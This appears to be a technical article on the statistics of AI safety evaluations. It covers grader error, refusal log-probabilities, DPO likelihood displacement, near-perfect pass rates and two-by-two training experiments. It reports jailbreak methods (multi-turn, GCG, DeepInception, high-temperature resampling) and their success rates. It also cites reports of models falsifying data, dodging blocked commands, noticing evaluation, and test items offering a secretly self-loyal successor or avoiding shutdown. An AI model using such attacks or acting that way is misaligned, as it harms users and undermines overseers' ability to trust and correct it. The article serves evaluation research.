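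Training against a grader can have a stronger effect. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that led a model to give harmful replies that the grader confidently misjudged. In the earlier example, the true failure rates are 20% with neither choice, 12% with A, 12% with B and 4% with both, so A removes 8 points with or without B. If B is training of this kind and cuts the grader's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.50, the observed rates are 18%, 10.8%, 6% and 2%, even with perfect specificity. A then appears to remove 7.2 points without B but only 4 with it, a false redundancy of 3.2 points.

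Two studies in the table of error rates argue that their graders' mistakes make their results conservative, *SARSteer* because of false alarms and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* because of missed failures. Both arguments work if the grader's error rates are the same for all the models compared, but neither study breaks down its published counts by training method or defence. In the curriculum study, average harmful-reply rates were 23.5% with standard DPO and 9.9% with the new method. If the grader had caught 95% of failures under standard DPO but only 60% of the subtler ones under the new method, the true gap would have been about 8 percentage points instead of the measured 13.6.

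### What better grading gains

Choosing a better grader helps, but a newer model isn't necessarily better. On the 200 replies in the curriculum study, graders' agreement with people ranged from 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 93.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Leaving out the three small graders in Bin Safi's comparison cut the ratio between the highest and lowest compliance rates on the Qwen replies from 24.8 to 2.0. Non-refusal rates still differed by at least 10 points.

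Asking the same grader again helps much less, because repetition removes random noise but not consistent bias. Gemini's three votes disagreed on 12.1% of the Qwen replies, but the compliance rate was between 16.6% and 17.0% whichever vote Bin Safi used. A majority vote changed each small grader's compliance count by at most three replies in 900.

Counting only the replies that two different graders both flag can reduce false alarms, but it can also miss more failures. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a human check of 500 replies by a Qwen model. People confirmed as harmful 14% of the replies flagged by a Granite grader, 79% of those flagged by HarmBench's classifier and 88% of those flagged by both. But of the harmful replies that at least one grader caught, Granite caught 85% and HarmBench's classifier 30%, so only about 15% were caught by both. Graders can also share mistakes. In *A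 Coin Flip for Safety*, averaging several graders' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings, and some requests had near-unanimous but wrong labels.

The same team tried keeping only the 41 requests that graders judged most accurately. This raised average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Some of the gain may be luck, since the team chose the requests using accuracy on the same labelled data. The smaller test also covers a different mix of requests, which may not include the harms a developer most needs to know about.

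*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that model rankings changed little in 1,000 simulations with random label errors, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 with the original ranking. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. An interaction can also be wrong even when the ranking is stable, because it depends on the distances between rates. In the earlier example where the grader's specificity fell only for the model with both choices, the four models kept their order, but the interaction went from zero to 5.8 points.

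## Whether token probabilities predict what models do

An evaluator can avoid grader errors by measuring the model's token probabilities, but these are a useful measure of alignment only if they change with the model's behaviour. Experiments that recorded both from the same models show that the relationship depends on which probabilities the evaluator uses and where in the reply they come from.

### Margins during a jailbreak

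Park and colleagues make the most detailed case for graded measures. They used the logit margin, which is positive when a model scores complying words above refusing ones. They ran three attacks on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 60 harmful requests for each of the 12 attack-model pairs. The multi-turn attack leads up to the request over three earlier turns, GCG appends machine-optimised text to it, and DeepInception puts it inside a fictional template. Llama Guard 3 judged whether each attack succeeded.

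| Model | Attack | Judged success | Average margin before the first token | Average margin over the reply | Correlation with internal refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Multi-turn | 5.0% | 1.45 | −1.42 | −0.70 |
| Llama | GCG | 8.3% | 0.62 | −0.99 | −0.78 |
| Llama | DeepInception | 55.0% | 4.43 | −0.11 | −0.79 |
| Mistral | Multi-turn | 5.0% | 4.51 | −0.31 | −0.17 |
| Mistral | GCG | 56.7% | 3.14 | 0.16 | −0.46 |
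| Mistral | DeepInception | 80.0% | 3.04 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | Multi-turn | 40.0% | 11.97 | −0.12 | +0.33 |
| Qwen | GCG | 76.7% | 7.13 | 0.71 | −0.31 |
| Qwen | DeepInception | 58.3% | 7.86 | 1.18 | +0.17 |
| Gemma | Multi-turn | 18.3% | 4.67 | 0.47 | −0.21 |
| Gemma | GCG | 33.3% | 4.46 | 0.68 | −0.38 |
| Gemma | DeepInception | 38.3% | 4.63 | 0.89 | −0.30 |

Attacks with nearly equal success rates could differ widely during the reply on Park and colleagues' map, where harmful requests average 0 and harmless ones in the same format average 1. DeepInception succeeded on Llama about as often as GCG did on Mistral (55.0% and 56.7%). Before the first token, the successful attacks in these two conditions were close together, at 0.35 and 0.30. Over the reply, they were at 0.84 and −0.17. Nine pairs of conditions had success rates within 5 percentage points of each other, and the median distance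 between the two conditions in a pair was 0.57.

Some of these distances are hard to interpret. Mistral's average margin over the reply was lower for harmless requests than for harmful ones when GCG's text was attached, so the scale is reversed in that case. Two of the 12 conditions had only three successful attacks.

Mistral received the same harmful question through two attacks. In its reply to the multi-turn attack, which failed, refusing words became more likely than complying ones at the 5th token. In its reply to DeepInception, which succeeded, this happened only at the 42nd token. Across all 720 replies, the margin of complying over refusing words began positive and then averaged below zero in 40.0% of failed attacks but only 7.7% of successful ones.

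The margin also partly predicted whether an attack would succeed. The margin before the first token correctly ranked a random successful attack against a random failed one 68% of the time. Averaging the margin over the first five tokens raised this to 77%, slightly better than searching for refusal keywords (75%). But the results varied widely, and on Qwen under GCG the five-token average was barely better than chance.

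A two-by-two experiment depends on averages, and the average margin can rank attacks differently depending on where it is measured. On Mistral and Qwen, the average margin before the first token ranks the three attacks in the reverse order of their success rates. Averaged over the whole reply, the margin ranks them correctly on Llama, Mistral and Gemma, and swaps two of them on Qwen. The attacks differ in format, which probably shifts the starting margin whether or not the model complies. The whole-reply average avoids much of this problem, but an evaluator can compute it only after the model has produced the reply.

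Park and colleagues checked whether the margin reflects more than word choice by comparing it with activations, the numbers that a model's layers pass to one another. They found the direction in the middle layer that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then used how far the activations lay along it over the first five steps as an internal signal of refusal. The margin rises with compliance and the internal signal rises with refusal, so the two should be negatively correlated. They were in 10 of the 12 conditions, strongly on Llama but only weakly in several others, and both exceptions were on Qwen. The internal signal is an imperfect standard, since a direction derived from harmful and harmless requests may partly reflect the requests' topics.

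The researchers attribute the Qwen result to their fixed, handwritten list of English words. They also built lists from the words most typical of successful attacks and of other replies. Counting these words in Llama's finished replies ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time, compared with 77% for the handwritten list. Under DeepInception, the handwritten list did no better than chance because the replies often avoided standard refusal phrases. But the new lists relied on words such as "phishing" and "rootkit", and their accuracy fell to about 65% on other attacks and models.

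The margin was still useful for stopping attacks. Park and colleagues halted any reply in which refusing words had not outscored complying ones within five tokens, and the overall attack success rate fell from 39.6% to 13.1%. The rule halted no replies to plain harmless questions, but it did halt 46% of replies to harmless questions written in an attack's format. Taken literally, the absence of halts on plain harmless questions means that refusing words briefly outscored complying ones in every one of those replies, so a negative margin at a single step does not amount to a refusal.

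### What the first token shows

Many evaluators look only at the first token, which takes less compute. Burdisso and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as its first token on harmful requests, but spread probability more evenly across tokens on harmless ones.

*Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) sorted about 3,000 chats into refusals, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation using only the first token's log-probabilities. Its classifier compared each chat with the three most similar ones. It was right more than 99% of the time on three small models and two reasoning models, and 97% to 98% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, where only the top 20 tokens' log-probabilities were available.

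However, Kainan and Zychlinski labelled the prompts, not the replies. Every harmful request counted as a refusal, whether or not the model refused it, so the classifier could score well just by detecting harmful requests. Some evidence suggests that it detected more than that. Incomplete requests, such as one to translate a sentence the user forgot to include, landed near the refusals, and the models tended to reply to these requests that they couldn't help.

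The best-known evidence against first-token measures comes from models several generations old. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to six Llama 2 and Mistral models. They compared the letter that had the highest first-token probability with the choice in the written reply. A trained classifier, 99% accurate on a hand-labelled test, identified the written choice.

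On opinion questions, the model's first-token answer differed from its written answer 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% for the largest. On the knowledge test MMLU, the two differed 51% of the time for the smallest model, whose accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. The first-token method compared the probabilities of the answer letters even when the model was far more likely to begin with "Sure" or to refuse. On MMLU's questions about moral scenarios, the smallest model refused every question in writing, but the first-token method still recorded an answer each time.

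The first-token result was also more sensitive to the prompt. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers were more evenly spread. Wang and colleagues reduced the mismatch for five of the six models by telling them to start their replies with an answer letter.

Later work shows that this remedy has a drawback. Epifantsev and colleagues took 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and made a second version of each without the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B answered each open question ten times and Qwen3 8B eight times. The researchers counted refusals by matching phrases. They then told the models to answer the original questions with only a letter, and recorded the most likely next token.

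That token was almost always a letter, even on questions that the model usually refused in open form. Multiple-choice accuracy was about the same for questions the model never refused and questions it usually refused, and it did not correlate significantly with refusal. The letters therefore reflected the model's knowledge but did not predict which questions it would refuse to answer in open form.

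The researchers tested 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. They traced the fall in refusal probability described earlier, from about 0.5 to 0.05, to the instruction to give only a letter. This instruction also raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Showing the options didn't cause the fall, and a sentence introducing the question as multiple choice left the refusal probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Three wordings of the instruction gave similar results, as did moving it between the system prompt and the user's message.

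Epifantsev and colleagues also switched off the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, this raised the probability of "I" from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads had little effect. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the rise was small and didn't occur in Qwen.

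In their check of the refusal token, about 40% of Qwen's replies that opened with "I" or "As" were not refusals, compared with roughly 13% for Llama. These tokens opened 94.4% of Qwen's refusals to the open questions and only 0.8% of its other replies, but the other replies outnumbered the refusals by 77 to 1. This matters for any first-token measure because the share of false alarms depends on how often the model refuses, which training choices are meant to change.

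### Preference margins that grow while refusal falls

DPO's implied margin between the preferred and rejected replies can grow while the preferred reply becomes less likely, so the margin can improve while behaviour gets worse. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can satisfy the DPO objective by pushing the rejected reply's probability towards zero, regardless of what happens to the preferred reply.

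Because the gap between the two replies is measured in log-probability, it is easier to widen by making the rejected reply less likely than by making the preferred reply more likely. Cutting the rejected reply's probability by nine percentage points, from 10% to 1%, widens the gap by 2.3, while raising the preferred reply's by the same amount, from 10% to 19%, widens it by only 0.64. If the two replies are similar, an update that suppresses one may suppress the other too. The lost probability then goes to other replies, which may include ones the developer doesn't want.

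*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the preferred reply's probability "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the probability moves to a reply with the same meaning. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on a single prompt to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". When they trained the small model OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

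Their explanation concerns the way models compute token logits. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, and the model's internal state is another vector of the same length. The token's logit is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Here is an example with vectors of two numbers and only three possible tokens:

| Token | Vector | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
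|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 0) | 2 | 72% | 0 | 50% |
| Never | (2.2, 1) | 1 | 27% | −6.2 | 0.1% |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | −2 | 1% | 0 | 50% |

The internal state starts at (1, −1.2). The gap between "No" and "Never" widens fastest when the state moves in the direction of the difference between their vectors, (−0.2, −1). Moving the state by five times this difference brings it to (0, −6.2). The subtraction cancels most of what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the small part that remains points towards "Yes".

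The margin between "No" and "Never" grows from 1 to 6.2, although the model is now as likely to answer "Yes" as "No". A graded measure that added up the probabilities of both negative answers, as refusal log-odds do for refusing tokens, would have revealed the problem, because the log-odds of a negative answer fall from 4.3 to 0.

Razin and colleagues then tested whether this happens in safety training. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, they generated two replies from the model they were about to train, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over other replies and used a reward model to break ties. The models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals, and DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another.

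Although the sole aim of the training was to make the models refuse, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama 3 8B, with similar drops on held-out prompts. An evaluator who measured only the margins on the training pairs would have concluded that the training was working.

The choice of pairs made a large difference. Razin and colleagues used the model's internal states to score how similar the two replies in each pair were. When they trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, refusal rates rose instead of dropping. Adding ordinary supervised training on the preferred replies also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

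Displacement has persisted in newer models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers that describe it. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that standard DPO lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected replies in models that take images as well as text. They tested for false descriptions of images, among other things, but not for refusal. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews the explanations and reports that several research groups attribute displacement to pairs of similar replies, although they measure similarity in different ways.

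Even when the preferred reply keeps its probability, the margin can be a poor guide. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters with DPO and an extra term that supported the preferred replies. Suppression of the rejected replies accounted for at least 96% of the growth in the margin. Yuan did not test refusal. The study measured three tasks on questions about company filings, with eight training runs:

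| Task | Change in log-probability of the correct answer, per token | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a passage | −0.15 | −0.5 points |
| Calling a software tool | −1.04 | −3.5 points |
| Choosing one of five category labels | −1.47 | −30.2 points |

The drops in log-probability ranked the tasks correctly by loss of accuracy, but they weren't proportional to it. Log-probability fell 1.4 times as much for the labels as for the tool calls, while accuracy fell nearly nine times as much. Accuracy on the labels also didn't track the margin during training. It fell from 93.8% to 58.7% as the margin reached about 3, then recovered slightly to 63.6% as the margin grew to nearly 7.

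The margins depended on the model's numerical precision. At the reduced precision Yuan used for training, the average margin was 8.1 for pairs that taught a writing style and 4.9 for pairs that taught tool choice. When Yuan measured the same trained models without reducing the base model's precision, the averages were 2.5 and 4.0, reversing the order. So an evaluator should measure all four models in a two-by-two experiment at the same precision, preferably the one users will run them at.

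### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so the first token they generate is part of the reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain varied much less than answers to the same prompt from different chains. In GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

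The first sentence of the reasoning sometimes determined whether the model complied. On a request about identity theft, the researchers started the reasoning of a distilled Llama model (one trained to imitate a larger model's outputs) with different opening sentences and generated 15 completions from each. The average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the opening described the model as "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0.00 when it described someone asking the model how to commit identity theft.

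Both openings began with the words "Okay, so". The first token would therefore have been the same whether the model went on to refuse or comply, and a list of refusal tokens would have missed the difference. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually over the chain, so no single early sentence would have been a reliable place to measure it. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a grader that produced many false positives in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap between 0.98 and 0.00.

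The end of the reasoning can also matter. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) estimated refusal from the internal states of reasoning models as they worked through harmful requests. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score stayed high through much of the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. An evaluator who measured halfway through would have found the two groups similar.

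Kainan and Zychlinski avoided the problem by giving their reasoning models an empty block of reasoning and measuring the next-token probabilities. This shows how a model would begin its answer if it skipped the reasoning, but people normally let these models reason first. A better method is to sample several full chains of thought for each prompt and measure the refusal probability at the first answer token after each one.

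As with unequal prompts, averaging log-odds instead of probabilities can hide the chains that lead to compliance. If the refusal probability is 99.9% after eight chains and 0.1% after the other two, the average probability is 80%, but the average log-odds correspond to a probability of 98%.

A late refusal in an ordinary reply causes a similar error. The multi-turn attack on Llama had a positive average margin before the first token but failed 95% of the time. Measuring over the first several tokens catches some of these refusals, but someone has to read the whole reply to catch those that come after a few paragraphs.

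### Checking the measure in all four models

None of these experiments compared a graded measure with behaviour in all four models of a two-by-two design. A measure that works well in three of the models can still give the wrong interaction if training changes its meaning in the fourth. Suppose that a refusing token nearly always leads to a refusal, except in the model with both training choices, which has learned to begin some helpful replies with "I understand":

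| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that open with a refusing token | 50% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 0 points |
| Share of those replies that are refusals | 98% | 98% | 98% | 80% | |
| Share of other replies that are refusals | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | |
| Actual refusal rate | 50.0% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% | −16.2 points |

Adding B to a model that already has A raises the refusal rate by only 3 points, although the two choices appear to work independently when measured on the first tokens.

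To detect this, the evaluator can sample replies from each model to the same prompts and, for each model, have people label 100 replies that open with a refusing token and 100 that don't. For the model with both choices, the estimate of 80% would have a margin of error of about ±8 points, small enough to distinguish it from 98%. The check takes 800 labels. The prompts should include some that each model refuses and some that it answers, or there won't be enough replies of both kinds.

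The evaluator can also group the prompts by refusal log-odds and compare how often each model refuses at each level. If the four models refuse equally often at the same log-odds, differences in log-odds can be used to compare their tendency to refuse. A strong correlation within each model isn't enough to show this. On Mistral, successful GCG attacks had higher starting margins than failed ones, but GCG succeeded 11 times as often as the multi-turn attack despite having a lower average margin.

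Refusal log-odds are most likely to pass these checks in models that answer without reasoning first, on ordinary requests that call for a written reply. With reasoning models, the evaluator has to repeat the checks at the start of the final answer. Letter probabilities are not a substitute for measuring refusal, because telling the model to choose a letter makes it less likely to refuse. A DPO margin isn't a substitute either, because it compares two fixed replies and doesn't measure how likely the model is to write a different one.

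## What pass rates near 100% can show

Released models often fail safety tests so rarely that chance has a large effect on any comparison between them. Two successive training choices might each cut the failure rate tenfold, yet the evaluator might see only two failures before them, one after the first, and none after the second.

### Scores from 2026

A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that its developer publishes at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test that uses harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The score is the share of prompts to which the model replied without helping with the harm. Anthropic tested models through the API (the interface for software developers) without a system prompt, and on claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

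| Where tested | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, no system prompt | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 96.94% (± 0.21) |
| claude.ai | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 99.54% (± 0.07) |

(A newer model followed in November, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

The results table gives margins of error but no prompt counts. If the margins are 95% intervals for independent replies, Fable 5.1's scores come from about 3,600 replies through the API and 28,000 on claude.ai.

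With samples this large, an interaction can be detected even when pass rates are near 100%. Fable 5.1 failed 1.7 points more often than Opus 5 without the system prompt and 1.0 point less often with it. This is a crossover interaction of −2.7 points in the failure rate, with a margin of about ±0.8. But the models' reasoning settings differed, and their system prompts may have too. Most of the gap without the system prompt came from requests about illegal substances. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse these requests and then add details meant to reduce harm, and Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many of those details as failures.

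Scores from different versions of a test can't be combined in this way. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 put Fable 5 at 98.51% on claude.ai, nearly the same as Opus 5 at 98.54%. By September, Opus 5's score was unchanged, but Fable 5's had risen to 99.54%, making its failure rate less than a third of Opus 5's. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of the evaluation. An evaluator should therefore run all four models of a two-by-two experiment on the same version.

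OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores even closer to 100%. Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions. In a test of whether models try to get around a blocked command, Astra never tried, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs. OpenAI warns that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

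### Zero failures

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is roughly 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

| Result | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 100 harmful queries on which an outside firm's automated attacker got useful information from Fable 5.1 | 3.0% |
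| 0 of 200 trials | 1.5% |
| 0 of 20,000 runs in which Astra falsified data after prompts explained the harm this would do | 0.015% |
| 0 of 54,218 simulated coding tasks in which OpenAI's monitor gave Astra its highest severity rating | 0.006% |

A model that fails 0.5% of the time would pass all 200 trials in the second row 37% of the time.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 200 replies include ten to each of 20 prompts, the 1.5% limit applies only to the average over those 20 prompts. Even if 14% of all similar prompts always failed, a random sample of 20 would have a 5% chance of containing none of them.

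The usual formula for a margin of error, 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n], doesn't work for pass rates near 100%. It gives a margin of zero for a perfect score, and just below 100% it can give a range that goes above 100%. Fable 5.1, for example, scored 99.90% (± 0.15) on child-safety prompts through the API, a range that extends to 100.05%. Two failures in 2,000 replies would give the same score, and with that result an exact method would put the failure rate between 0.01% and 0.36%.

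Log-odds have a worse problem, because the log-odds of zero failures are ln 0, which is undefined. Analysts often add a small number to the counts of failures and passes before taking the logarithm. In this example each model gives 200 replies:

| Added to each count | Neither (28 failures) | A alone (4) | B alone (4) | Both (0) | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.81 | −3.87 | −3.87 | −7.60 | −1.68 |
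| 0.5 | −1.80 | −3.78 | −3.78 | −5.99 | −0.24 |
| 1 | −1.79 | −3.67 | −3.67 | −5.30 | +0.26 |

Because the table counts failures, the first two rows suggest synergy and the last suggests redundancy. The data aren't enough to tell which is right. Even if the other three rates were known exactly, the interaction would be +1.8 if the true rate with both choices were 1.5%, and it would fall without limit as that rate approached zero.

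### Telling small rates apart

Suppose one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.1%. In 200 replies from each, the first would be expected to fail twice and the second probably not at all. Even if the second model never fails, the first must fail at least six times for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The first model would fail that often less than 2% of the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the evaluator needs about 1,100 replies from each model.

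An interaction takes more replies to estimate than a single difference does. If four rates are equally uncertain, each with variance σ², the difference between two of them has variance 2σ² and the interaction has variance 4σ². The interaction's standard error is therefore √2, or about 1.4, times that of a single difference. The factor of two given earlier compares the interaction with a main effect, which averages two differences. For four models that each fail about 1% of the time, 1,000 replies per model give a margin of ±0.9 percentage points for a difference and ±1.2 for the interaction. The interaction's margin is larger than the failure rates.

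In log-odds, the margin depends almost entirely on the number of failures. With k failures from each model, the margin for the interaction is about ±3.9/√k. Reducing it to ±0.5 takes about 61 failures per model, which requires roughly 6,200 replies from each at a failure rate of 1% and 61,500 at 0.1%.

In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times across the same 54,218 tasks. If the tasks are independent, Astra's rate is between 30% and 69% lower, which is enough to establish a difference between the two models. But even in a test this large, an interaction estimated from four models with about 50 flags each would have a margin of ±0.55 in log-odds.

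### Using probabilities to look below the floor

Suppose one model writes a particular harmful sentence once in 10,000 replies and another writes it once in a million. Neither is likely to write it in a test of 200 replies. But their log-probabilities for the sentence differ by 4.6, and an evaluator with access to token probabilities can calculate this difference without waiting for a failure.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such probabilities to predict failures in much larger samples. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a Claude model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions. The researchers chose one sentence containing the harmful information and multiplied the probabilities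 of its tokens, each given the query and the tokens before it. In some tests they used only the probability of a key word in that sentence. These calculations need only one pass through the model per query.

The forecast uses the ten queries with the highest probabilities. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extend the line to rarer queries. Suppose the top 1% of queries in a test of 1,000 have probabilities of at least 0.01%, and the top 0.1% have at least 1%. Then −ln p halves, from 9.2 to 4.6, as the queries become ten times rarer. If it keeps halving at that rate, the highest probability should be about 10% among 10,000 queries and 32% among 100,000.

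The team tested this on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

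Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence misses replies that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key word. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Three quarters of the time, they correctly predicted whether any query would exceed a 50% chance of success.

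The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which fails if attackers adapt to the model. They also assume that the top ten already follow the straight line, and a line fitted to ten points can be off by chance. The team tested extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, far short of the billions of queries that deployed models receive.

Estimating an interaction from forecasts adds avoidable uncertainty. If each of the four models' forecasts has an independent error of about one order of magnitude, the interaction in log-probability has an error of about two orders of magnitude. The evaluator can instead compare measured probabilities on the same queries in all four models, which requires no extrapolation, but the result then describes only those queries.

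### Rare failures on many prompts

The forecasts depend on how failures are spread across prompts, which an average doesn't show. An earlier study of Llama 2 reported 89% success for an attack that only varied the decoding settings, and 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their repeated-sampling experiment on the same model to find out why. The earlier study counted the first attack as successful if any of 392 replies succeeded, but gave GCG only one reply per prompt.

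To separate the effect of the settings from that of the number of attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies to each of their 100 prompts under every setting. The success rate of a single reply mostly stayed near 20%, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, success became less likely on many prompts, but others that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally.

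Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of the 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do. At a higher temperature, the first 20 succeed 84% of the time and the other 80 succeed 4% of the time. The average success rate for a single reply is 20% in both cases. With 49 replies per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one success is 20% at the low temperature and 89% at the higher one.

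Repeated sampling alone can therefore look like a strong attack. On another set of 160 prompts, the team sampled 50 replies to each unmodified prompt at temperature 2, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in a published comparison scored 88% on the same model under a similar rule, though with a different grader. In that comparison, the success rate for unmodified prompts was 31% with one reply each.

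### Harder prompts, more replies or graded measures

If four models have log-odds of failure of −4, −6, −6 and −8, then A and B each subtract 2 and don't interact on that scale. The failure rates are 1.8%, 0.25%, 0.25% and 0.03%. To estimate the interaction in log-odds to within ±0.5, an evaluator needs about 59,000 replies from each model, or 237,000 in total. Taking more replies from the models that fail least often could reduce the total to about 161,000.

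If harder prompts raised the log-odds of failure by 6 in every model, the failure rates would be 88%, 50%, 50% and 12%, and about 420 replies per model would be enough. Developers often make their tests harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced more difficult safeguard tests, and OpenAI replaced tests on which recent models scored near the maximum with conversations its existing models had handled poorly. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these conversations don't represent ordinary use. Using fewer replies also depends on A and B having the same effects on hard prompts as on easy ones, which the evaluator can't confirm from the hard prompts alone.

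Choosing hard prompts by their results can create a false interaction. Suppose all four models fail 2% of the time on each of 10,000 prompts, so neither training choice has any effect. The evaluator keeps the roughly 200 prompts on which the model with neither choice failed, and runs only the other three models on them. The recorded failure rates are 100%, 2%, 2% and 2%, an apparent redundancy of 98 points. Fresh replies from all four models would remove the error in this case. If prompts differ in difficulty from model to model, the evaluator should also select them with a model outside the experiment.

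When an evaluator samples several replies per prompt and averages the results, the pass rate still estimates how often a single reply passes. Counting a prompt as failed if any reply fails instead measures resistance to a persistent attacker. On a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

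Sampling more replies can't lower the observed failure rate below the grader's false-alarm rate, or show how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples. Partly for that reason, Apollo didn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

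Graded measures need far fewer replies and can use the original prompts, but they measure a narrower event than "any harmful reply", such as one sentence or a refusing first token. Training could make that sentence a hundred times less likely while the model still gives the same instructions in other words. To check for this, the evaluator can take the queries with the highest probabilities, sample several hundred replies to each from all four models, and have people read the replies a grader flags and a random sample of the rest.

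## Training experiments that combine two alignment choices

Tice and colleagues trained all four models of a two-by-two design from scratch and published a failure rate for each, so readers can calculate the interaction in both percentage points and log-odds. Other recent experiments also cross two training choices, but their published figures allow only part of this calculation.

### Filtering text about AI and adding alignment documents

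The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens. The first choice was to filter out text about AI. Using a list of terms, they flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including technical articles and science fiction about hostile machines, and replaced them with repeats of documents that had passed the filter. The second choice was to add synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and takes the aligned option. These made up about 1% of the training text.

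The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned action usually offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Of the questions, 2,671 come from blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts, and the synthetic documents describe similar situations. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which come from a textbook, so those questions test whether the documents' effect generalises. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

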